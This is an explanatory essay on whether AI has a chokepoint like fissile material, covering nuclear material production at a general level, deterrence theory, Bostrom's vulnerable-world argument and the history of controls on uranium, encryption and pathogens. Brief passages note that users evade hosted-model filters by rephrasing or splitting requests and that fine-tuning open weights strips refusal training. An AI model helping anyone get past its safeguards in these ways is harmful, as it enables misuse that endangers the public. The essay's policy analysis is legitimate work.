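# Fissile material as the barrier that kept nuclear weapons in the hands of states, and whether AI has an equivalent

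## Background: bomb material and AI models

Fissile material is the explosive ingredient of a nuclear weapon. Since 1945, nuclear weapons have given some fairly weak states a way to hold off much stronger ones, but no rebel army, sect or criminal gang is known to have had one. The usual explanation is that fissile material is very hard to make and that the governments that have it guard it. Capable artificial intelligence (AI) models may also strengthen whoever can use them. If nothing that goes into such a model is as hard to obtain as fissile material, small groups and even individuals might end up with power comparable to that of states.

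### Uranium, plutonium and how states make them

In a nuclear explosion, a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Physicists call an atom fissile if even slow neutrons can split it. Arms control specialists use the word more narrowly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, defines fissile materials as those that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and says that weapons use highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

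Nobody can mine bomb material, so anyone who wants it has to manufacture it or get it from someone who already has. Almost all soil, rock and water contains some uranium, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). Natural uranium is a mix of isotopes, which are versions of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot keep an explosive chain reaction going, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces.

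Enrichment, the route that starts from natural uranium, raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to rely on the very slight difference in their mass, which makes the process slow and expensive. Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 counts as low enriched, and a typical power reactor runs on 3.5 to 5 per cent. From 20 per cent upwards it is highly enriched uranium, or HEU, and weapons-grade material is about 90 per cent. The 20 per cent line is a convention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks it too generous, arguing that some uranium from just below the line could also be used in a weapon, though in larger amounts. Civil and military enrichment use the same technology, so the owner of a plant that makes reactor fuel can reconfigure it to make HEU. Operators can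 also dilute HEU with natural uranium to make reactor fuel, which would be of no use to a bomb-maker who stole it.

While a reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel with the intensely radioactive products of fission. Reprocessing separates the plutonium chemically from the rest. This is easier than enrichment in one respect, because plutonium and uranium are different elements and well-established chemistry can separate them. But the radiation makes the work difficult, since it has to be done behind heavy shielding with remote-handling equipment, and producing the plutonium in the first place requires a reactor. Here too, the civil and military processes are the same. *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study by the US National Academies, reports that five of the 31 countries with active nuclear programmes use plutonium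 in reactor fuel (China, France, India, Japan and Russia). It considers building and running plants to enrich uranium or produce plutonium beyond the reach of non-state groups.

### The significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material from peaceful uses to weapons. Inspectors cannot account for every gram in a large plant, so the agency needs a threshold, which it calls the significant quantity, for how much missing material should raise an alarm. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as roughly the amount at which the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive can no longer be ruled out. The threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 8 kg for plutonium.

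The HEU figure counts only the uranium-235, so one significant quantity is about 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium but 125 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent. For natural uranium, the significant quantity is ten tonnes, because it would have to be enriched first.

The IAEA uses these figures to plan inspections, though people often mistake them for the least material a bomb requires. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that they determine how often inspectors must visit a site to prevent anyone from removing one significant quantity between visits. They include an allowance for material wasted in manufacture. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about who might be building the bomb and uses a smaller figure for plutonium. Money is also a factor, since Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require the IAEA, which is already short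 of funds, to inspect about twice as often. The National Academies make the common mistake when they write that a nuclear device requires only 8 kg of plutonium and attribute this to the IAEA. The significant quantity is still useful as a unit of account if it is understood as an administrative threshold. It also gives a sense of scale, because a very large industrial effort produces only kilograms of material for each weapon.

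IAEA inspections are a check on governments. Each government is responsible for protecting its fissile material from thieves. The agency can help when a government asks, but it has no authority over how the government guards or locks up the material.

### Dirty bombs, and who has nuclear weapons

News reports about terrorism sometimes confuse nuclear explosives with "dirty bombs". A nuclear explosive gets its energy from a chain reaction, so it needs fissile material. A dirty bomb uses an ordinary explosive, such as dynamite, to scatter radioactive material. It involves no chain reaction, so the radioactive material need not be fissile. According to *Dirty Bombs*, a fact sheet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a nuclear explosive is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb. Most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill anyone or cause severe illness, and the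 ordinary explosive would do more harm than the radioactive material.

A dirty bomb could spread contamination over anything from a few streets to several miles, and the panic and cleanup could cost a great deal. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, nobody had set one off as of late 2022. A group that did would be no closer to a nuclear weapon, because it would still have no HEU or plutonium.

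Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main international agreement against their spread, recognises five of these as nuclear-weapon states: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. The other four are India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Together the nine had about 12,187 weapons at the start of 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The United States and Russia hold almost 86 per cent of them. No non-state actor, meaning a group or individual that does not act for a government, is known to have had a nuclear weapon, although the National Academies note that several terrorist organisations have sought nuclear or radiological weapons.

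### How developers make an AI model

The AI models discussed here are the general-purpose ones used in chatbots and in software "agents" that write programs or carry out other long tasks with little supervision. Such a model is a neural network, a very large web of connected, simple processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Engineers also call the weights parameters, though strictly that word covers a little more. Together, the weights determine what the model produces in response to any input.

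The weights are set by training rather than written by hand. A program feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, such as passages of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. After enough rounds, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else that no engineer put in deliberately.

All this takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts with advice from nominees of over thirty countries, describes two main stages. In pre-training, the network learns from a large and varied body of data, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This takes less compute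 but much more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A developer does the expensive part of training, pre-training, once and then uses the model many times, but it can keep refining the model for as long as it likes. The French company Mistral, for example, previewed its model Large 4 in October 2026 and then gave it three more weeks of post-training before the full release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the model's score on one test of programming work rose from 28 to 41 per cent in that time. Mistral made this improvement by continuing to train the weights it already had.

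At the end, the developer has a file. Large 4 has a trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill a terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. The file can be copied to another drive or over a network, and the copy works as well as the original.

### How people run one

Running a trained model is called inference. Each time somebody puts a question to a model, a computer has to pass the question through the network's weights, which takes compute, though far less than training did. Mistral has also released a compressed version of Large 4 that, as Stanciuc reports, runs on four of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Pre-training runs for leading models use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, though that range is not specific to Large 4. Four such chips are still expensive for a private person, but an organisation that could never have trained a model of this size may well be able to run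 it.

The compute needed to run a model has lately become more important. Many current models are "reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers have found that letting a model work for longer often gives better results on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science. Agents also need more compute because they may run for hours. So two people with the same weights do not necessarily have the same capability, because the one with more chips can run more copies at once or let each copy work on a problem for longer.

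The other thing that decides what a user can do is who holds the weights. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers under the owner's control. Users reach the model through a website or app, or by sending it requests from their own software, and they never have the file itself. ChatGPT works this way. The owner can filter what goes in and what comes out, look for signs of misuse, close an account, and correct a fault for every user at the same moment. These controls leak. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can sometimes still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. But the owner does at least have something to control, and can withdraw the model altogether. (A developer may also keep a model entirely to itself and offer outsiders no access at all.)

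An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run on their own or rented machines. Large 4, for example, is available on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. People who have the weights can also change them through fine-tuning, or further training on a small amount of extra data. Fine-tuning will adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, and it will also undo much of the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. The developer cannot see any of this happening or take the model back. A site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it and pass it on.

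"Open-weight" is not quite the same as "open source", although the press often treats them as the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Without it, outsiders can use and alter these models freely but could not easily recreate them from scratch. This matters little to someone who only wants to use one. The best models are still hosted ones, but their lead is small. On the general index that Mozilla used, the top four models at the start of September 2026 were all closed, the next four were all open, and the average gap between the two kinds was about four months.

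## Equalization: how a weapon can raise the weak to the level of the strong

Equalization happens when a weapon or technology lets a weaker party deter or seriously harm a much stronger one. Deterring an opponent means frightening it out of doing something, usually attacking. The weaker party only needs to be able to make an attacker lose more than it could hope to gain, or to do damage far out of proportion to its own size. It does not have to become richer or better armed in general.

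The argument that AI would carry this effect further down than nuclear weapons did has seven steps:

1. A few nuclear weapons let a weak holder deter a strong one.
2. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material.
3. Only states have been able to make fissile material.
4. So nuclear equalization stopped at states.
5. AI has no input that a few actors can withhold in the same way.
6. AI gives its holder a comparable power to harm or deter.
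7. So AI would equalize down to groups and individuals.

The fourth step does not quite follow, because a group that cannot make fissile material might still steal it, buy it or receive it as a gift. The argument also depends on governments having guarded the material they made.

North Korea is the best test of whether a small arsenal deters a great power. Every nuclear weapon physically requires fissile material, but whether only states can make it depends on what their programmes have cost and on whether the material or the practical skill was the real obstacle. The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to other governments, and his sales show how much of a weapons programme a buyer could get from a private network. Terrorists' attempts to get a bomb help show whether equalization really stopped at states. Compute is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, and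 the main reason to doubt that it will be a similar barrier is that anyone can copy model weights. The claim that AI can give the weak power comparable to that of the strong rests on measurements of uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it.

### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell complained that newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons but had hardly touched the most urgent question: "How difficult are these things to manufacture?" He recalled that before the bomb appeared, many people had assumed that splitting the atom would put the weapon within reach of almost anybody, including "some lonely lunatic in a laboratory". If they had been right, he argued, small states would have become as powerful as great ones, and the state would have lost much of its power over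 the individual. But he inferred from President Truman's remarks about keeping the secrets from the Soviet Union that the bomb was fantastically expensive and that only three or four countries had the industry to make one.

Orwell connected this with a general rule. When the dominant weapon of an age is expensive or hard to make, the age tends towards despotism, and when it is cheap and simple, ordinary people have a chance. Workshops almost anywhere could make muskets, which Orwell thought made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could easily move it, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Tanks, battleships and bombers had the opposite effect, because only an industrial state could build them. By Orwell's count, five states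 could wage war on the grand scale in 1939, and only three could by 1945.

He allowed that the rule had exceptions. He also said that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". A cheap weapon does not equalize the two sides if a rich opponent can block it just as cheaply.

Orwell expected the bomb to concentrate power because it was so costly. Two or three "monstrous super-states" would have it and would probably agree, without saying so, never to use it on one another. They would threaten only people who could not retaliate, and subject peoples and oppressed classes would lose any hope of a successful revolt. He called this outlook a permanent "cold war" and a "peace that is no peace".

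At the end of the essay, Orwell considered the opposite case, a bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock. He thought it might have thrown the world back into barbarism or ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state, but he did not say which was more likely. His own examples don't help much in deciding, because a musket kills one person at a time. A rebellion armed with muskets needs thousands of people to carry them, and therefore a cause that thousands support, whereas one person could use a cheap bomb without any such support.

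What happened lies between his two cases. Pakistan and North Korea, neither of them rich, both have the bomb. So the weapon did come within reach of some weak states, which Orwell did not foresee, but not of the lonely lunatic. His rule divides weapons into cheap and costly, when the more useful thing to know is who exactly can afford them. (AI models fit the rule awkwardly, because training one is expensive and copying it costs almost nothing.)

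### Gallois and Waltz on small arsenals

In the same month a French admiral, Raoul Castex, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne vers la fin d'une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024), he predicted that weak nations as well as strong ones would have atomic bombs. The weak ones might have fewer, but the number would matter little because each bomb was so powerful. This became the French idea of the *pouvoir égalisateur de l'atome*, the equalizing power of the atom.

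General Pierre Gallois, one of the founders of French nuclear doctrine, declared in *Apologie de l'armement nucléaire* (1960) that there need no longer be strong nations and weak ones. He took Denmark as his example. It had never managed to make Germany respect its sovereignty, and now faced an overwhelmingly stronger Soviet Union. If Denmark had a single submarine carrying nuclear missiles, hidden from any enemy in the North Sea, an invader would risk losing half a dozen large cities to gain the coast of Jutland. Gallois admitted that firing would be a kind of suicide for Denmark, and that its government might well prefer to surrender. But the invader could not count on surrender, and if it guessed wrong, it would lose far more than Jutland was worth.

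The Danish threat works because it is out of proportion to the prize, but only when the country's existence is in danger. Gallois thought a small country's threat was believable only if the country had to choose between near-total destruction and servitude. Charles de Gaulle made the same point in 1963 when he said that deterrence "is proportional to the stake", as Fried records in *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*.

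The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a deterrent force has to meet three requirements. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back. Its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. And nobody should be able to set the weapons off by accident or without authority. Waltz thought a poor state could meet these requirements with ten real weapons and ten dummies, if it let others believe that it had more, because nuclear weapons are small and easy to move and hide. An attacker would have to be sure of finding them all. In 1962 the American air force promised that it could destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee all of them.

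Waltz then asked whether the weak could deter the strong, and answered that China could, even though its missiles were unreliable at the time and its bombers were obsolete. He granted that the Soviet Union might have located nearly all of them, but this would not have reassured Soviet leaders, since a few missiles might still get through to Soviet cities. He also thought weak states could make such threats believable more easily than strong ones, because they could lose so much so quickly in a conventional war that people would expect them to use whatever they had.

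*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critique in The National Interest, sums up this position as a belief that the bomb is the great equalizer in international politics. That summary is right about security but too broad about power. Waltz also held that great powers owe their status to their economic, technical and military resources, and that a small arsenal does not make a country one of them. He did not think nuclear weapons were much good for blackmail either. If an Arab state threatened to destroy Tel Aviv unless Israel left the West Bank, nobody would believe it, because it could not carry out the threat without danger to itself. In his view, nuclear blackmail had worked, if at all, only when one country had a monopoly of the weapons or had already committed troops and suffered losses in a war.

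The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *More Will Be Worse* that Waltz relied too much on governments calculating their risks sensibly. The large organisations that look after nuclear weapons have routines, blind spots and accidents. This is a serious objection to Waltz's claim that the spread of nuclear weapons would be safe, but a less serious one to the claim that they equalize, since an accident-prone arsenal can still deter an attacker.

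Both Gallois and Waltz assumed that bombs are hard to make. Gallois wrote that their spread would be very dangerous if they could appear by a sort of spontaneous generation. But a country first needed an economic, industrial and intellectual base, and he thought that a country with such a base would also have leaders who understood what the weapons meant. Waltz similarly thought unstable governments were the least likely to start a long and expensive weapons programme. For both of them, the difficulty of making the bomb limited the number of holders and also screened them. An equalizing technology that anyone could acquire would lack this screening, so their reasons for being calm about equalization would not apply to it.

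### North Korea

North Korea is poor and isolated, and it has dozens of warheads while the United States has thousands. If Gallois and Waltz are right, those dozens should be enough to keep it safe from invasion.

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, and so far the United States has not attacked it. The United States and its allies have attacked three other adversaries, none of which had a bomb. An American-led coalition overthrew the government of Iraq in 2003. Libya gave up its nuclear programme at the end of that year, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear sites of Iran, which could enrich uranium but had not built a weapon.

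The comparison is suggestive, but North Korea was already hard to attack before it had the bomb. In 1994, twelve years before its first test, the American government considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon and decided against it, in part because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul, the South Korean capital. China also has an interest in keeping its neighbour from collapsing. Nobody can say how much protection the bomb has added.

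The limits that Waltz described are easier to see. North Korea's arsenal has not forced American troops out of South Korea, and years of tests brought more United Nations sanctions. The arsenal has not brought much standing either. Waltz observed in *Waltz Responds* that there is little prestige in joining a club that already includes Pakistan and North Korea. The first step of the argument therefore holds in a narrow form. A few nuclear weapons probably help a weak state avoid conquest, but they do not make it the equal of a strong one in anything else.

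### Joy on weapons that need only knowledge

The fifth step, that the next dangerous technology may lack anything like fissile material, is older than today's AI. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the case in the magazine *Wired*, in an article called *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He compared nuclear, biological and chemical weapons with three newer technologies: genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules). Nuclear weapons had needed rare raw materials and protected information, at least for a time, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large undertakings. The new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He was especially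 worried about things that copy themselves, since whoever releases one needs no factory to make more. His remedy was relinquishment, which meant giving up whole lines of research.

Joy was writing about weapons and accidents in general, and his argument needs some changes to apply to AI. Training a leading model takes so many chips that knowledge alone is not enough, but the file containing the trained model is closer to what he feared.

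### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

What would have happened if the bomb itself had been like this? In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, worked through the possibility in more detail than Orwell had. His story begins with Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines Szilard discovering that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. (In reality, of course, this does nothing of the kind.)

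Szilard first tries to keep the discovery secret. But other physicists will not stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Before long, any inventive science student could work it out. So he goes to Einstein, and together they write to President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. Instead of building the bomb, as it did in reality, the American government might try to ban nuclear physics, which would mean closing university departments without giving a reason. Some of the expelled students would guess the reason and tell their friends, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery anyway.

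The government could still try to restrict the materials. It could never eliminate metal, but it could ban glass and seize batteries. People would hide some of them, though, and the political will for such measures would probably come only after several cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and anyone caught with forbidden materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. Even then, the knowledge of how to build one would survive, or someone would rediscover it.

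All this follows from changing one fact, so that everybody already has the ingredients. Secrecy fails in the story, and it did not last in real history either. The Soviet Union had its own bomb four years after the United States, but governments could still fall back on controlling the material.

Bostrom assumes only that a very small fraction of any population would destroy a city if it could, out of hatred, delusion, revenge, greed or curiosity. If *N* people have the means and each has an independent probability *p* of using it, the expected number of attacks is *Np*, and the probability of none is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*Np*). If *p* were one in a million, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the chance of any attack with nine holders would be about one in 110,000. With ten million holders, there would be ten attacks on average, and the chance of no attack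 would be about one in 22,000. Bostrom himself expects that if a bomb that could destroy a city were easy to make, hundreds of people would each destroy at least one.

He also notes that ease is a matter of degree. Suppose five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky, low-powered bomb. Terrorist organisations with money would be much more dangerous than they are now, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead release a disease that kills billions, a single success would be catastrophic. The more damage one attack can do, the harder it can be to carry out and still endanger civilisation. Civilisation could therefore survive the loss of a chokepoint such as fissile material in some cases, depending on how difficult attacks remain and how much harm one success can do.

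The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy nukes, and worries about the downsides of relying too heavily on government to prevent them. Bostrom left open whether technology is moving that way. His thought experiment describes what would follow if mass destruction became easy, but is not evidence that it will.

### Amodei's use of Joy

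Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could bring about something like this. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Joy's comparison with nuclear weapons at length and takes a section title, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from the same passage. Amodei imagines a world in which anyone can rent an AI more capable than any human expert, and worries most about biological weapons.

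The calculation above treats the people able to attack as a random sample of the population, which Amodei thinks they are not. Someone with the skill to start an epidemic probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot of self-discipline, and so has much to lose. The people most inclined to mass murder mostly lack that skill. Ability and motive have tended not to coincide, which has kept *p* low among the few who could do great harm. A model that coached unskilled people through the work would add capable people with a higher *p*, increasing both the number of people able to attack and the share of them who wanted to.

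Amodei quotes Joy but omits the sentence about knowledge alone. Joy thought that knowledge would be enough, whereas Amodei points out that much of the relevant information is already public and that people are held back by a lack of practical know-how and the ability to fix what goes wrong. He thinks AI is dangerous because it may supply that skill. He also calls Joy's essay too pessimistic and rejects its remedy, the broad relinquishment of technologies. He proposes instead that companies make their models refuse and filter dangerous requests, that governments legislate, starting with transparency rules, and that society build up its defences against disease.

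The first of these measures does depend on a chokepoint, which is the owner's control of a hosted model. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models, and Amodei fears that competitors will leave such filters out to save money. Owners have no such control over open-weight models, so Joy's argument applies more strongly to them than to the rented AI that Amodei describes.

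Amodei thinks the best objection is that most violent loners would lack the patience for a project that took months, even with help, and that disease may not appeal to them as a weapon. He does not expect attacks as soon as they become possible. But he regards these obstacles as very flimsy protection, because motives change and patient, ideologically driven terrorists also exist.

### Destroying and bargaining

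Joy, Bostrom and Amodei are writing about destruction, while Gallois and Waltz were writing about deterrence, which is a kind of bargain. Denmark in effect promises to leave Soviet cities alone if the Soviet Union stays out of Denmark. The Soviet government knows who is making the promise and what it has to do in return. It can also rely on Denmark to keep its word, because firing without being attacked would be suicide.

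A group without territory can offer very little of this, since it has no border for anyone to respect. It usually wants a change, such as the release of prisoners or the withdrawal of an army, so it has to use the kind of threat that Waltz thought worked badly even for states. Its threat may be easier to believe than a state's because it has no cities to bomb in return, but that also makes its promises harder to trust. A government that gives in has little assurance that the group will not be back the next month with another demand.

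Thomas Schelling, an American economist who helped found the theory of deterrence, took the possibility of bargaining more seriously. In a 1984 passage reproduced in *Schelling on Who Will Have the Bomb?*, he described some recent terrorists as having "more passion than perseverance". He thought an organisation with the money, teamwork and discipline to build a nuclear bomb would be different, with both time and reason to consider how to use it for influence, but he conceded that the threat might be diplomatically unwieldy. His reasoning also depends on the bomb being difficult to build, because that difficulty ensures that whoever holds it is patient and organised. If the bomb were easy to acquire, passionate and impatient groups would have it too.

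Bargaining would become even harder as the weapon got cheaper and more groups owned it, and each owner could get less by threatening to use it. The nine states that now have nuclear weapons can each negotiate in their own name. If thousands of groups could destroy a city, giving in to one would not stop the others and would probably encourage them. After an anonymous attack, the victims might not even know whose demand they had refused.

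The sixth step of the argument refers to a power "to harm or deter", but AI might let a small group do as much harm as a state without deterring anyone from attacking the group. Amodei makes a similar distinction in a footnote. Seizing power takes enough strength to overcome everyone else, so he worries most about large actors doing it. He also worries about small actors causing destruction, which takes little strength wherever defence is much harder than attack. If he is right, AI could both concentrate power, as Orwell expected, and disperse it, as Joy feared.

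Some non-state actors could still bargain. The Islamic State governed millions of people in Iraq and Syria in the middle of the 2010s. It had a front line that others could agree not to cross and towns it did not want to lose, so with a nuclear weapon it could have practised deterrence much as Waltz described. Ransomware gangs, which lock up a company's data and demand money for the key, bargain successfully without any territory, because the harm is reversible and enough victims get their data back for others to think it worth paying. Much of the damage that AI could help people do to computer systems is also reversible, unlike a nuclear explosion or an epidemic. If small groups do gain real bargaining power from AI, such attacks are a likely place for it to start.

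## What makes an input a chokepoint

A government can restrain a dangerous technology without banning it if it controls something that everyone needs in order to use it. Such an input is a chokepoint when a capability cannot do without it and a few actors can withhold it from everyone else. Seven conditions make this easier to check:

1. The capability needs this kind of input.
2. Nothing else will do the same job.
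3. The input is hard to make.
4. Few actors make it.
5. Using it or giving it away leaves less for others.
6. Outsiders can notice when someone makes it or moves it.
7. Inspectors can tell its dangerous form from its civil uses.

A would-be monopolist usually controls only one version of an input, which may have substitutes even if the input itself is necessary. Every route to a nuclear bomb starts from uranium, for instance, but the uranium doesn't have to come from any particular mine.

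Excludability is also not enough to make an input a chokepoint. An input is excludable if its owner can in practice keep others from using it. The owner of a bag of flour can lock it in a cupboard, but this gives her no power over baking. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) combines excludability with three other properties: whether outsiders can detect an input, whether they can measure it, and whether few firms supply it. The paper contrasts physical goods with information, which people can copy at almost no cost (the "copy problem"). Information therefore fails the requirement that giving an input away should leave its owner with less of it.

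The need to separate dangerous uses from civil ones comes from arms control. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), examined 24 military technologies and found that two things affect whether states can agree to limit them. If a weapons plant looks like a civil one, other states need intrusive inspections to detect cheating. If the technology is also used widely in both the economy and the armed forces, those inspections reveal too many other secrets for governments to accept.

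### Uranium ore

In the 1940s the United States and Britain tried to control the world's uranium supply. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He wanted ore for the project's factories and wanted to keep it from the Soviet Union. *Combined Development Trust* (2014), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes the effort. A secret survey collected information on more than fifty countries, and in 1944 the two governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy mineral rights. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project passed tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. In 1945 Belgium granted the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union.

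That December, Groves (1945) reported to Robert Patterson, the American Secretary of War, that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. He put their share of the large low-grade deposits that somebody might develop in ten years or more, regardless of cost, at only 35 per cent, with the rest in Russia and Argentina. He told Patterson that complete control was impossible, but he thought Russian resources "far inferior" and probably unusable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

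The Soviet government sent geologists all over the country to look for uranium and invested heavily in new mines. The deposits they found in Central Asia were so remote that they would take years to develop. Most of the early ore therefore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948 the Soviet Union had enough ore for industrial-scale production, and it tested a bomb the next year.

Only high-grade uranium ore was scarce, but the Trust had assumed that all uranium was. The Idaho National Laboratory says this belief influenced governments and scientists during the war and just after it. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that the two allies held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but points out that low-grade ore is too abundant for anyone to control for long. The museum's history gives Groves's figure of 97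 per cent of current output as 97 per cent of the world's ore. A share of current output is a poor guide to how much ore a rival could mine if it did not care about the price.

The shortage did delay the Soviet programme somewhat. Ord reports that the programme's head estimated that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the start of its first plutonium reactor by about a year. By 1948 Groves had another reason for confidence. He believed the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skilled people to repeat what the Americans had done. He was badly wrong about that too, though industry was a more serious obstacle than ore.

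### Fissile material

Fissile material comes much closer to meeting the conditions. Every nuclear explosive needs it, and the only substitute for highly enriched uranium is plutonium, and vice versa. The Trust also bought thorium because it can be turned into another fissile isotope, uranium-233, but that takes a reactor, as making plutonium does. A government that gives away 25 kg of highly enriched uranium has 25 kg less, and the recipient cannot copy it.

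In *Toward Biological Security* (2002), the physicist Christopher Chyba writes that the need for reactors or enrichment plants puts "conspicuous bottlenecks" in the way of any weapons programme. Such plants are few, big and hard to hide. In 1992 international inspectors in North Korea found discrepancies showing that a reprocessing plant had run more often than the government had declared. But inspectors don't catch everything. Iraq made significant progress with enrichment while under inspection.

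Fissile material's main weakness as a chokepoint is that a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so Vaynman and Volpe class civil and military nuclear technology as hard to tell apart. But nuclear technology has few uses outside weapons and energy, so an inspector who visits an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks or car industry. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why governments have tolerated such intrusive inspections.

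### Strong encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its strength depends partly on the length of the key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. American law long treated the technology as a weapon. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that exporters needed licences under the US Munitions List, which covers items "inherently military in character".

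The Clinton administration wanted the police and intelligence agencies to be able to read encrypted messages when they had the authority. According to *Encryption Technology* (2001), from the Congressional Research Service, the government for years barred most exports of encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, and in 1996 it raised the limit to 56. It waived the limit for products with "key recovery", in which a third party keeps a spare key that the authorities can obtain. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country. But most companies did not want to build separate domestic and export versions, so the rules also affected what Americans could buy.

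This gave the government some power over companies but very little over the software. Anyone with an internet connection could download programs with 128-bit keys. A 1999 study from George Washington University found more than 800 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, at least 167 of them strong. Meanwhile, cheaper computing was making the permitted products useless. In January 1997 a codebreaker needed three and a half hours to find a 40-bit key. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long on the same equipment, but in 1998 a privacy group showed it could break one within days for less than $250,000. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits.

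Officials had conceded that strong products were available abroad, but argued that few people used them and that products with spare keys might displace them in time. This argument was reasonable for ordinary customers, who use whatever comes with their computer, but much weaker for terrorists and organised criminals, who had the most reason to find something better. The government also could not separate dangerous encryption from the civil kind, because the same program can protect a credit card number and a criminal's messages. Courts in California and Ohio added a further difficulty by ruling that the source code of encryption programs was protected speech, according to *Encryption Export Controls*, also from the Congressional Research Service.

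### Pathogens

A pathogen, or disease-causing organism, is a physical thing like plutonium, but it is harder for governments to guard because it reproduces. A laboratory that gives away a sample can grow more, and so can whoever receives it. Chyba adds that the organisms in past state weapons programmes came from natural outbreaks, that hundreds of collections around the world hold dangerous ones, and that the equipment for producing them has ordinary industrial uses.

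Outsiders also find biological weapons programmes very hard to identify. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites a study of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing such weapons since 1915. The study concluded that 18 of them probably never had a programme.

Turning an organism into a weapon is still hard. Chyba describes how a Japanese sect, Aum Shinrikyo, spent a great deal of money on biological weapons in the 1990s and failed. The sect failed because it lacked the skill, and nobody can lock up skill the way they can lock up fissile material. In a later article, *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control* (2006), Chyba expected automation to reduce the skill needed.

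Smallpox is an exception among pathogens, and the table leaves it out. Vaccination eliminated it from nature, and the virus now officially exists in only two guarded places, one in the United States and one in Russia (Chyba and Greninger, *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism*, 2004).

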